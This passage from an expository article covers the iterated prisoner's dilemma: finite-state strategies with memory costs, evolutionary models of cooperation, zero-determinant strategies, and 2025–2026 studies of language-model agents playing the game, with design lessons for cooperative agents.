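Other findings fit the theory less well. A player who economises on states should notice when some of them are redundant, but Oprea's participants did not. One four-state rule always required the same moves as the two-state rule with tit for tat's structure, yet they gave up 79 cents more to avoid it. The number of states also overestimated the burden of rules that only required counting. Participants gave up about 50 cents less to avoid the rule that switches after three defections than to avoid other four-state rules with as many transitions, because they counted to three instead of tracking separate states. The password machine's opening also only requires counting, so a long password may be less of a burden for people than g(N) implies.

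People in experiments also keep their punishing states. Oprea cites a review by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, in which always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together made up more than 70% of strategies in most studies. Grim trigger and tit for tat each have a punishing state. A player who knew the opponent would cooperate would drop it, but players in experiments don't know what the opponent will do. Tit for tat earns 1 a round against always defect, where always cooperate earns 0, and both earn 3 against another tit for tat. If a fraction x of opponents always defect and the rest play tit for tat, the punishing state adds an average of x points a round, so tit for tat does better than always cooperate whenever x is greater than λ. At a λ of 0.012, that means more than 1.2% of opponents would have to be defectors.

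## Evolving populations of machines

In the four-machine field, always defect came last because it had almost no machines left to exploit. An evolving population can reach the same state without an organiser choosing the entrants. Successful machines are copied more often, so a strategy that exploits others reduces their numbers and eventually has few left to exploit. Occasionally a mutant (a machine of a different type) appears, and the population may change again.

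### One turn of the cycle

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a finite population with three strategies: always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate. They found that the population cycles from always defect to tit for tat, to always cooperate, and back to always defect.

A small example shows why. Suppose 100 players each play a ten-round match against every other, with the usual payoffs. These are the row player's points per match:

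| | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |

After the matches, one player copies itself, and the copy replaces a player drawn at random. Each player's chance of being the one copied is proportional to its total payoff. Biologists call this a Moran process. A single newcomer that always scores the same as everyone else has a 1% chance of eventually taking over the population.

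1. *Tit for tat replaces always defect.* A lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 points a match and the defectors earn about 10, so it is more likely to die out than to spread. If luck produces eight such players, however, the 30 points they earn from one another put them ahead. A single tit-for-tat player takes over with a probability of 4.2%.
2. *Always cooperate replaces tit for tat.* Both earn 30 points from everyone, so selection does not favour either. A lone unconditional cooperator takes over by luck with a probability of 1%.
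3. *Always defect replaces always cooperate.* A lone defector earns 50 points a match, and takes over with a probability of 41%.

The population cannot skip a stage, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players also does worse than the others, earning 14 points a match while they earn nearly 30.

Tit for tat now loses 1 point per match for its second state, which is a λ of 0.1 per round. The table gives the chance that a single newcomer takes over and the share of time the population spends in each condition when mutants are rare and can be of either other type.

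| | No charge | 1 point a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat takes over from always defect | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Always cooperate takes over from tit for tat | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Always defect takes over from always cooperate | 41% | 41% |
| Time spent as always defect | 19% | 71% |
| Time spent as tit for tat | 80% | 27% |
| Time spent as always cooperate | 2% | 2% |

The payoff deduction more than triples the chance that always cooperate replaces tit for tat, because tit for tat now loses payoff for a punishing state it never uses. The deduction also makes it harder for tit for tat to get started among defectors. Together, these effects turn a population that usually cooperates into one that usually defects.

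Imhof and colleagues also included a deduction from tit for tat's payoff, and they still found that the population can spend almost all its time playing it. Their result depends on the size of the population and the length of the matches. Longer matches help tit for tat because the deduction and the first-round loss matter less. A larger population hurts it. With 1,000 players and the same deduction, tit for tat's chance of replacing always defect falls below one in ten million, because its players must grow to more than a hundred by luck before they earn more than the defectors. Always cooperate still has about a 3% chance of replacing tit for tat.

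The cycle does not depend on chance if mutation steadily supplies new players. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) modelled the same three strategies with equations in which a strategy's share grows when the strategy scores above average, and mutation turns some players into another type. For certain combinations of the mutation rate and the amount deducted from tit for tat's payoff, the three shares keep rising and falling in a repeating cycle.

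### Simulations with whole classes of machines

The three-strategy model leaves out grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, which have as many states as tit for tat. The first principle in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* is that the strategies allowed to evolve should be an unbiased, computationally equivalent set.

Linster (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, simulated populations of all machines with at most two states. Linster thought that Axelrod's second tournament favoured strategies like tit for tat because the entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first. Because the simulations included every machine of this size, only the rules of evolution could favour an outcome, and Linster tried several rules for mutation.

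The question was whether any population could keep mutants out. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if any small group of mutants does worse than the strategy's own players. In the repeated game this is too much to ask. Linster cites a proof by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum, who showed that two mutants can invade tit for tat together. One is the version of tit for tat that opens with a defection, and the other is tit for two tats:

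- Tit for tat alternates with the suspicious version and averages 2.5 a round in the long run.
- Tit for two tats overlooks the opening defection, after which both cooperate, and averages 3.
- Tit for tat and tit for two tats earn 3 from each other and from their own copies.

Tit for two tats therefore does better than tit for tat as long as a few suspicious players are around. Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware later extended the result to every finite mixture of strategies.

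Linster's simulations suggested a weaker kind of stability, in which some sets of machines kept out every permitted mutant although neither the individual machines nor their mixture at any moment was evolutionarily stable. The machines' shares could drift while the set of survivors stayed the same, possibly for a very long time. For example, tit for tat, grim trigger and always cooperate all earn 3 from one another, so their shares can drift. If a fraction y of the population always cooperates, a defector averages 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y, which is less than 3 while y is below one half. The mixture resists defectors until drift raises y above that level.

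Enumerating every machine becomes impractical beyond a few states, so other researchers evolved machines with genetic algorithms. In a 1996 study, the economist John Miller compared runs with accurate and misreported moves and found that they produced clearly different strategies. He did not penalize machines for having more states.

Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, did. The matches had a fixed number of rounds, and the starting population defected most of the time. Ho compared three conditions:

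| Charge | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | the population learned to cooperate |
| On the number of states | cooperation broke down |
| On how often a machine changes state | cooperation developed as it did without a charge |

Two grim triggers that cooperate for a whole match never change state, so a penalty for switching states does not lower their payoffs. A penalty for size does, because each machine has a punishing state even if it never uses it. A machine that counts rounds in order to defect in the last one has to change state in every round, so the switching penalty lowers its payoff substantially. That penalty may even have protected cooperation against the strategy that normally undermines it.

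Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, criticise Ho's simulations for lasting only 100 generations, which gives a population few chances to shift from one kind of behaviour to another. Nachbar's simulations of the finite game support this criticism, since cooperation there could look stable for long periods before it died out. Ho's runs are therefore better evidence about how cooperation starts than about how long it lasts.

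### Three theories of which machines survive

Theoretical results on long-run evolution seem to contradict one another. The same kind of game, with a small penalty for each state a machine has, leads to full cooperation in one theory, constant defection in another, and almost any outcome in a third.

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, use a modified definition of evolutionary stability. Players care about the long-run average payoff, and a machine M passes the test if the following holds for every possible mutant:

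1. The mutant earns no more against M than M earns against its own copy.
2. If those payoffs are equal, the mutant earns no more against its own copy than M earns against the mutant.
3. If those payoffs are equal too, the mutant has at least as many states as M.

Always defect fails in step 2. Tit for tat averages 1 against it, the same as always defect earns against itself, because losing one round does not affect the long-run average. But two tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other, while always defect earns only 1 against tit for tat. Tit for tat fails in step 3, because always cooperate earns the same in every match and has one fewer state.

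In Binmore and Samuelson's example, the machine that passes is "tat for tit". Like Rubinstein's Showoff machine, it opens with a defection and needs T to be below 5. Binmore and Samuelson prove that only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff survive, which in the prisoner's dilemma means steady cooperation after an opening phase. If a population earns a lower total, some larger mutant can identify the machine it is facing, earn as much against that machine as the machine earns against its copies, and cooperate with other mutants. The comparison ends before step 3, the only step that counts the mutant's extra states.

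Oscar Volij reversed the order of the last two comparisons in 2002, so that size counts before the mutants' payoffs against one another. Tit for tat can no longer invade always defect, because it has more states. Van Veelen and García report that always defect becomes the only machine that passes the stability test.

Russell Cooper's 1996 model subtracts a fixed amount from a machine's payoff for each state it has, instead of ranking payoff ahead of size. According to Muhammad and Joseph's summary, if that amount is small enough, every payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation can be approximated by a neutrally stable strategy, meaning one that no rare mutant can beat.

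A short calculation explains most of the disagreement. Suppose a fraction x of a population of defectors switches to tit for tat, and each state in a machine lowers its average payoff by λ. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 instead of 1 when they meet one another, which raises their average payoff 2x above the defectors', but their one extra state lowers it by λ. They spread if x is greater than λ/2. If λ is 0.01, they must make up more than 0.5% of the population.

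Binmore and Samuelson in effect let the complexity cost go to zero before the size of the mutant group does, so even a very small group is large enough to invade. Cooper keeps the cost fixed while the group shrinks to zero, so even a tiny cost stops the mutants.

| How the theory counts states | Can rare tit-for-tat players spread among defectors? | What is stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After both payoff comparisons | yes | only cooperation, after an opening phase |
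| Before the mutants' payoffs against one another | no | only always defect |
| As a fixed cost per state | only above a share of λ/2 | always defect, and machines with almost any payoff up to full cooperation |

Real populations are finite and real costs are positive, so neither limit describes them exactly. Which theory fits better depends on whether λ/2 is larger or smaller than the population share of one or two mutants, which is 1% or 2% in a population of 100.

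### Invasion by way of a harmless mutant

Neutral stability only protects against mutants that do better immediately. A mutant that does equally well can spread by chance, as always cooperate did in the cycle above when there was no penalty for extra states, and leave the population open to another mutant. Van Veelen and García call this an indirect invasion. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) studied the game without a penalty for states and found that no strategy is safe from indirect invasion if future rounds matter enough.

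Even with a fitness penalty for each state, drift can let always defect invade a cooperative population. For example, a mutant of a password machine can have the same states but play the opening defections and then cooperate whatever its opponent does. The mutant incurs the same penalty as the original and plays the same moves against the original and against its own copies, so it can drift to a large share of the population. Always defect then exploits it in every round after the opening.

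Van Veelen and García (2019), in the published version of their paper, extend Cooper's result to matches in which each round is followed by another with probability δ. Cooper's range of stable payoffs then shrinks and breaks up. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, their formulas give the following:

- A stable strategy has to defect in the first round, since opening defections are what keep its punishing states in use.
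- If δ is 0.9, the highest stable payoff is therefore 2.8 a round, not 3.
- If δ is 0.6, a strategy that opens with one defection can only be stable if it earns between 2.13 and 2.20, and one that opens with two can only be stable between 1.55 and 1.72. Nothing between 1.72 and 2.13 is stable.

Always defect resists invasion better than any of these strategies. With a positive state cost, it has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share of the population that any group of mutants must reach before it can spread. If δ is 0.9, the barrier stays at 5.6% even when the cost is almost zero, because a cooperative mutant loses the first round to a defector. In a match that never ends, the barrier is λ/2, the same threshold as in the calculation above, and it falls to zero as the cost does.

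In van Veelen and García's simulations, not every population ends up defecting. When the penalty for each state is small, some mutants are at almost no disadvantage in a population of always defect and can still lead to cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat, for example, defects forever against a defector and against its own copy, so its only disadvantage is the penalty for one extra state. If it becomes common by chance, an unconditional cooperator can invade, because the cooperator earns 0 against it in the first round and 3 in every later round, while the suspicious players earn 1 per round from one another.

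The simulations used the same four payoffs, with state costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero. In endless matches, a cost of 0.1 almost eliminated cooperation. As the cost fell, average cooperation rose toward the level reached when states had no cost. With a cost of 0.01 and δ at 0.85, cooperation fell as the population grew, because a mutant with a small disadvantage is less likely to spread by chance in a large population.

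Cooperation did not reach 100% even as the payoff deducted for each state approached zero, although Binmore and Samuelson's theory might suggest that it would. Their proof requires mutants to be able to identify the machine they are playing. When the deduction is almost zero, machines that cooperate only part of the time can keep unused states for a permanent punishment like grim trigger's, and a mutant that experiments with such a machine sets off that punishment.

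### Outscoring everyone and still losing

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies that seemed to dominate any opponent. Players using them remember one round and choose their moves with fixed probabilities. Some of these strategies, which Press and Dyson called extortionate, guarantee that a player's gains are, say, three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. A player's gain is its average payoff above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Extortionate strategies belong to a larger class, the zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs.

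The construction works because, in a very long match, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates is the same whether one counts from round 1 or round 2. This means that the player's chance of cooperating after each outcome, minus 1 if it cooperated in that outcome, averages zero over the match. If the player makes this difference proportional to its own gain minus three times the opponent's, that quantity must also average zero.

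| Last round (own move first) | Own gain | Opponent's gain | Own gain minus three times the opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 = 0.27 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 26 keeps every entry between 0 and 1, though other divisors also work. The calculation does not use the opponent's strategy, so the opponent can't change the ratio. It can raise its payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's payoff three times as fast.

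The extortioner never earns less than its opponent in a long match:

| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average | Opponent's average against its own copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two extortioners earn only 1 against each other because each one's gain above 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. This limits how far the strategy can spread in a population. Among win-stay lose-shift players, a rare extortioner averages 2.36 while the others average 3. When extortioners are common, they average 1 against one another, while a win-stay lose-shift player averages 1.45 against them. Win-stay lose-shift therefore grows at any mixture of the two, even though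 it scores less than the extortioner in every match between them. Among players who always cooperate, extortioners spread at first but stop at four-ninths of the population, where both types average 2.5.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, made this argument with a related strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff at exactly 2. It beats win-stay lose-shift by averaging 2.455, but its copies average only 2 against each other. Win-stay lose-shift drove it to extinction from every starting share they tried. Simulations with 1,024 players agreed with the equations.

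They also started populations with this zero-determinant strategy and let its four probabilities mutate. After about 500 generations the populations had become generous cooperators, which cooperate after mutual defection about 42% of the time. Without mutation, the original strategy would have beaten these cooperators by 2.125 to 2.11. But most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are no longer zero-determinant, so the strategy did not persist in the population.

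An extortioner could do well if it recognised its copies and cooperated with them. Adami and Hintze think this advantage would not last, because opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, find that extortion plays a temporary role in large populations, helping them move from selfish strategies to compliant ones, whose players never earn more than their partners.

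Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested a much wider range of strategies in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*. They paired each of 164 strategies from the Axelrod library with every other in populations of 2 to 14 players, and ran each Moran process 1,000 times. Zero-determinant strategies were poor at invading and at resisting invasion in every population larger than two. In a population of two, no player meets a copy of its own strategy, so outscoring the opponent is enough to succeed.

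Knight and colleagues also trained three machines to take over populations. Two of them, with 16 states each, developed a handshake, an opening sequence that lets a machine recognize its copies. One opens with two cooperations and a defection and keeps cooperating only if its opponent did the same. The other defects against almost everyone except its copy. Strategies with handshakes were the hardest to replace, while the best invaders cooperated with most opponents and retaliated against defectors. Handshakes therefore emerged from selection alone, although these machines faced no penalty for having more states. The populations were tiny and the process included no mutation, so the experiments couldn't show whether mutants that imitate a handshake would eventually undermine it.

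### Large populations with frequent mutation

Most of these models predict that cooperation will come and go. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found conditions under which it lasts. Players remember one or two rounds and cooperate with a set probability after each possible history. In every generation, each player plays one or two partners, then either switches to a random new strategy or compares its payoff with another player's. It is more likely to copy the other player's strategy if that player did better.

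The populations reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma in the study, including games where taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation. The conditions were these:

- The population had at least about 1,000 players. With 100, many prisoner's dilemmas remained at a low payoff.
- About 1% of players switched to a new strategy in each generation. In one demanding game, where cooperating costs 95% of the benefit it gives, the population cooperated nearly all the time when this rate was between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01% it spent more time defecting.
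- Payoffs influenced copying fairly strongly, but not so strongly that chance played no part. A population needs some luck to escape from defection.
- New strategies were often close to deterministic, with many probabilities near 0 or 1. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly instead, far fewer games reached the maximum.

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, had already found that mutation helps cooperation, but with at most 200 players. Nowak explains the difference by the second stage of the cycle. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards leniency until defectors can exploit them. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies. It also shortens periods of defection by supplying more players that behave like tit for tat. In a population of 100, frequent mutation shortens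 periods of cooperation as well.

Memory mattered most when Nowak allowed only nearly deterministic strategies, the 16 tables with one round of memory and the 65,536 with two, and gave each move a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. Populations reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the two-round tables but not with the one-round tables. Yi and colleagues' search suggests this is because no one-round table both recovers from mistakes and resists exploitation, while eight two-round tables do. When the 65,536 tables met in Benítez's tournament, with equal weights and no mistakes, the winner defected most of the time, exploiting the kind of opponents that evolution had removed.

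A larger population helps cooperation in Nowak's model but harms it in van Veelen and García's, and their different assumptions could explain why. Van Veelen and García penalize machines for having more states, and in a large population even a small penalty reliably eliminates the machines that lead away from defection. Nowak puts no penalty on memory, and the 1,000 players produce about ten new strategies in every generation, so a reciprocator always appears before long. Nowak did not test whether cooperation would survive a penalty on memory.

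## Designing cooperative AI agents with limited memory or computing

Nowak's simulations put no penalty on memory, but AI agents face one. Most of them run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agent's only information about earlier rounds is what its developer puts in the prompt, the text it receives before each move, and every token takes time and money to process. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested dozens of these models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, often against the machines that Axelrod and his successors used.

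### Language models as tournament players

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Six had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, which the models were told, and lasted at most 30 rounds. Over five phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies.

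The stopping probability made the largest difference. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, another round is so unlikely that no punishment can outweigh the gain from defecting. In that setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out by the third phase. At 10%, both models cooperated in more than 85% of their moves. GPT-4o mini gained one copy and Gemini none. A conventional program that estimates which of four simple machines it faces and plays the best reply clearly did best, growing to seven copies. Each tournament ran only once, so a gain of one copy means little.

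*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classic strategies. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate and sometimes forgive. The paper reports an average advantage of 12.6 wins, but wins are a weak measure because a strategy that always defects also wins most of its matches.

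Singh and colleagues also compared the models with people, but with only ten participants, and the results conflict. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt to a change in its opponent's strategy and people took 5.4, but according to the introduction, people adapted faster. The model's payoff is also puzzling. It cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and earned 4.25, but a player who cooperates that often can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 a round.

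*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the largest sample, with 25 models from seven developers. The models played ten-round games, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma they faced up to 13 fixed strategies. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A developer who measures one model therefore learns little about its replacement. The figures for the strongest models are also rough, because each played only one game per setting.

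### Which small machines the models resemble

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model directly for its reply to every possible previous round, 50 times each, which gave a table of the kind Benítez enumerated. The prompt labeled the moves L and R and did not name the game. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | Closest machine | Table | Where it differs |
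| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | 1011 | nowhere |
| GPT-4o | grim trigger | 1000 | nowhere |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | win-stay lose-shift | 1001 | cooperated 21 times in 50 after mutual defection |
| GPT-5 | between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver | 1001 or 1011 | cooperated 27 times in 50 after exploiting the other player |
| Llama 3.3 70B | a generous tit for tat | 1010 | cooperated 13 times in 50 after being exploited |

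In an endless game, all five rules cooperate with their own copies and are in equilibrium with them. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama remain in equilibrium. Forgiver does not, because these payoffs are at the boundary described earlier. A constant defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, which averages 3 in an endless game but 3.01 with the chance of stopping, because later rounds then count slightly less.

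Small machines therefore describe these models well, but partly because the prompt showed only one previous round, which left the models nothing older to use. When Pal and colleagues showed two rounds, four of the five models still cooperated after mutual cooperation, whatever had happened in the round before it. Claude, the fifth, defected if the other player had exploited it two rounds earlier.

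The description also holds for only one prompt at a time. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini play close to always defect. Llama switched to grim trigger when the prompt stated any stopping probability. In Affonso's games, the same Llama model cooperated in 14% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 22% after its opponent defected, which does not resemble generous tit for tat.

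Other studies infer the rule from play, which is harder. Payne and Alloui-Cros counted how often each model cooperated after each outcome. When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 3% after being exploited, 20% after exploiting and 8% after mutual defection. That is closer to grim trigger than to tit for tat, which would always cooperate after exploiting. In a tournament with the other two models, the older Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 99%, 63%, 65% and 40% of the time after the same four outcomes, and no two-state machine fits those rates well.

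Affonso measured only how models respond to the opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93% of cooperations and 4.5% of defections, which Affonso calls close to tit for tat. Gemini 3 Flash had rates of 84% and 0.3%, which Affonso reads as consistent with grim trigger. But tit for tat also defects right after a defection, so telling the two strategies apart requires seeing what a model does when the opponent returns to cooperation.

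Short matches make it harder to tell which strategy an agent is using. If both players cooperate for all ten rounds, their moves fit always cooperate, tit for tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift perfectly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) therefore records separately the games that fit one rule, several rules or none, and takes a fit to show only that the play resembles the rule. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trains a classifier on four known strategies and keeps only labels with a probability above 0.9. Grim trigger is not among the four, so the classifier can only mislabel a model that plays it or leave it unlabeled.

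### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write a whole strategy before the match and leave the moves to ordinary code. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each wording of the request. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds. The cooperative and neutral ones mostly opened with cooperation and broadly followed tit for tat. One advantage of writing strategies as code is that a person can read and test them before anyone uses them.

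Willis and colleagues also reversed each move with a probability of 10%. Without errors, Claude's cooperative strategies written from the plain prompt earned 2.99 a round from one another. With errors, they earned 2.07, less than the 2.25 that two tit for tats earn at any error rate. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62 with errors.

They then let aggressive, cooperative and neutral players compete in a Moran process with 12 players, four of each kind. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. This is how often the aggressive players took over when the models wrote strategies from the plain prompt:

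| Model | Study | No errors | 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | Willis and colleagues | 14% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Willis and colleagues | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Zúñiga Bolívar | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zúñiga Bolívar | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Zúñiga Bolívar | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Zúñiga Bolívar | 2% | 14% |

If all strategies did equally well, aggressive players would take over in a third of cases. Errors made them take over more often for every newer model and every prompt style, but usually only moved the rate towards a third. Errors therefore weaken the selection against aggression more than they make aggression successful. Each result comes from a single set of 75 strategies per model and prompt style, and another set from the same model might do better or worse.

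When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive strategies improved relative to the cooperative ones for all four newer models. Asking an agent to improve its strategy can therefore make exploitation more profitable.

### How much of the past an agent should see

A developer can limit an agent's memory by showing it only the most recent rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this window from 0 to 80 rounds for seven models in four games. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and matches could last up to 500 rounds. Cooperation fell as the window grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds with a window of two rounds and in 21% with a window of 80. Agents shown no history, however, mostly defected.

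To check whether prompt length was responsible, the experimenters kept it the same and replaced the history with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length. An old defection stays in a long window for many rounds and keeps provoking retaliation. Most of the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the window's length, so a short memory is worth testing but is not a general rule.

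A short window can also keep an agent from identifying its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a reasoning model that sees ten rounds and plays against tit for tat, grim trigger and other fixed opponents. Once grim trigger has defected for more than ten rounds, its earlier cooperation drops out of such a window, and the agent can no longer distinguish it from always defect.

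### Design lessons and their limits

An agent's score depends on its opponents, so it should be tested against several fields rather than in one tournament. Playing 50 rounds against each of the 26 two-state behaviours takes only 1,300 moves. Covering the 1,054 behaviours of machines with up to three states would take 52,700, somewhat more than the 32,000 that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected. Results against individual opponents are more useful than the agent's rank because they can show whether it keeps cooperating with machines that retaliate, limits its losses to always defect, and exploits machines that never fight back. Unlike these fixed machines, real opponents may study the agent, as in Gilboa and Samet's blackmail. The tests should also use the wording that the agent will be given in use, since one added sentence can change its strategy.

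*Agents should use strategies that recover from errors.* Two of the five rules that Pal and colleagues found are identical to grim trigger and Forgiver, which recover badly when the players move simultaneously. The four-state TFT-ATFT does better, but its guarantee doesn't cover error rates as high as the 10% in Willis and colleagues' experiment.

*Exercising the responses that protect cooperation may help preserve them.* When each extra state lowers a player's payoff, players drop the punishments they never use. An AI agent could lose its punishments in a similar way if a developer shortens its instructions or trains a smaller model on records of its ordinary behaviour. Those records would contain only cooperation, so the smaller model would have no examples of retaliation to learn from. This is an analogy, since the theorems are about finite automata, not training.

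The password machine keeps such a response in use by opening with it. The machine also repairs errors, as a hand calculation shows. Suppose two copies with two opening defections are cooperating and one defects by mistake:

| Round | Player who slipped | Partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | D | C |
| 2 | C | D |
| 3 | D | D |
| 4 | D | D |
| 5 | C | C |

Each player earns 7 points over the first four rounds instead of 12, and then cooperation resumes. Any other single error also sends both copies back to the start together. With one opening defection, the machine is win-stay lose-shift with a defecting start.

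The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates only with partners that know the password. Against tit for tat, it repeats a four-round cycle in which each player averages 1.75 points a round, although both are willing to cooperate. Exchanging the password also lowers the score when two copies meet. In a ten-round match, each gets 26 points instead of the 30 it would get from constant cooperation. The design suits a group of agents that share a protocol and meet many times.

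*Making limits known to both sides.* In theory, two players that cannot count to the last round can cooperate in a game of known length. A language model usually doesn't have to count, because its prompt contains the whole history or the round number. When Pal and colleagues told models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. When they said "at least ten", it never defected. In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round 9 and in none in round 10. Where a developer can hide the end of the game, doing so is therefore easier than capping memory. A cap helps only if each side can check the other's, and an agent's owner can add memory without telling anyone.

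### Building stable machines automatically

As future work, Muhammad and Joseph propose a method they call resource-aware synthesis. A designer would state a goal, such as steady cooperation from some point on, and a program would construct a finite-state strategy that meets the goal and that no player would want to replace with one that uses fewer resources.

They have not built such a program, but their results suggest how one could work:

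1. Take the payoffs, the cost λ per state and the goal as inputs.
2. Limit the size of the search. At λ = 0.2, the bound given earlier allows a machine that averages 3 a round at most 11 states.
3. For each candidate pair, follow the states until they repeat and check whether the cycle meets the goal.
4. Find the best loop against one machine, and reject the pair if the other machine earns less than that.
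5. Search for smaller machines that earn nearly as much, and reject the pair if the saving in states outweighs the loss in payoff.

Steps 2 and 5 are the difficult ones. Five states already allow millions of behaviours, so a search of machines with up to 11 states can't check every one.

For steady cooperation between two identical players, a formula gives the best number of opening defections without a search. Let a = (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from one defection divided by the loss from one round of punishment. The best number is at least 1 and is one of the two whole numbers next to a + √(a² + a). With the usual payoffs, a is 1 and the formula gives 2.41, which agrees with the two or three found earlier.

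The formula assumes that neither player makes mistakes and that both have the same known cost. A useful synthesis program would also need to check whether a machine recovers from errors and whether it cooperates with strangers, and the password machine does badly with strangers.

### Agents that read each other's code

According to *CoopEval*, a comparison of mechanisms that support cooperation, recent language models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. Cooperation can be an equilibrium even without repetition if agents can read each other's programs before they move. Moshe Tennenholtz named this program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's code as input.

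The simplest example cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each, and a player who submits anything else meets defection and earns at most 1. But two such programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other, so theorists have looked for programs that respond to what the other program does. One cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Another cooperates with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two copies of it always cooperate, after a chain of ten calls on average, and a constant defector earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 against it.

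If computing has a cost, a player can replace the proving or simulating program with one that always cooperates, still earn 3, and save that cost. The other player can then defect, and cooperation breaks down as it does between two grim triggers when states have a cost. The identity check avoids this problem because the other program detects the changed code and defects. Cooperation is stable as long as the check costs less than the 2 points that cooperation adds, but the program can't cooperate with one written differently.

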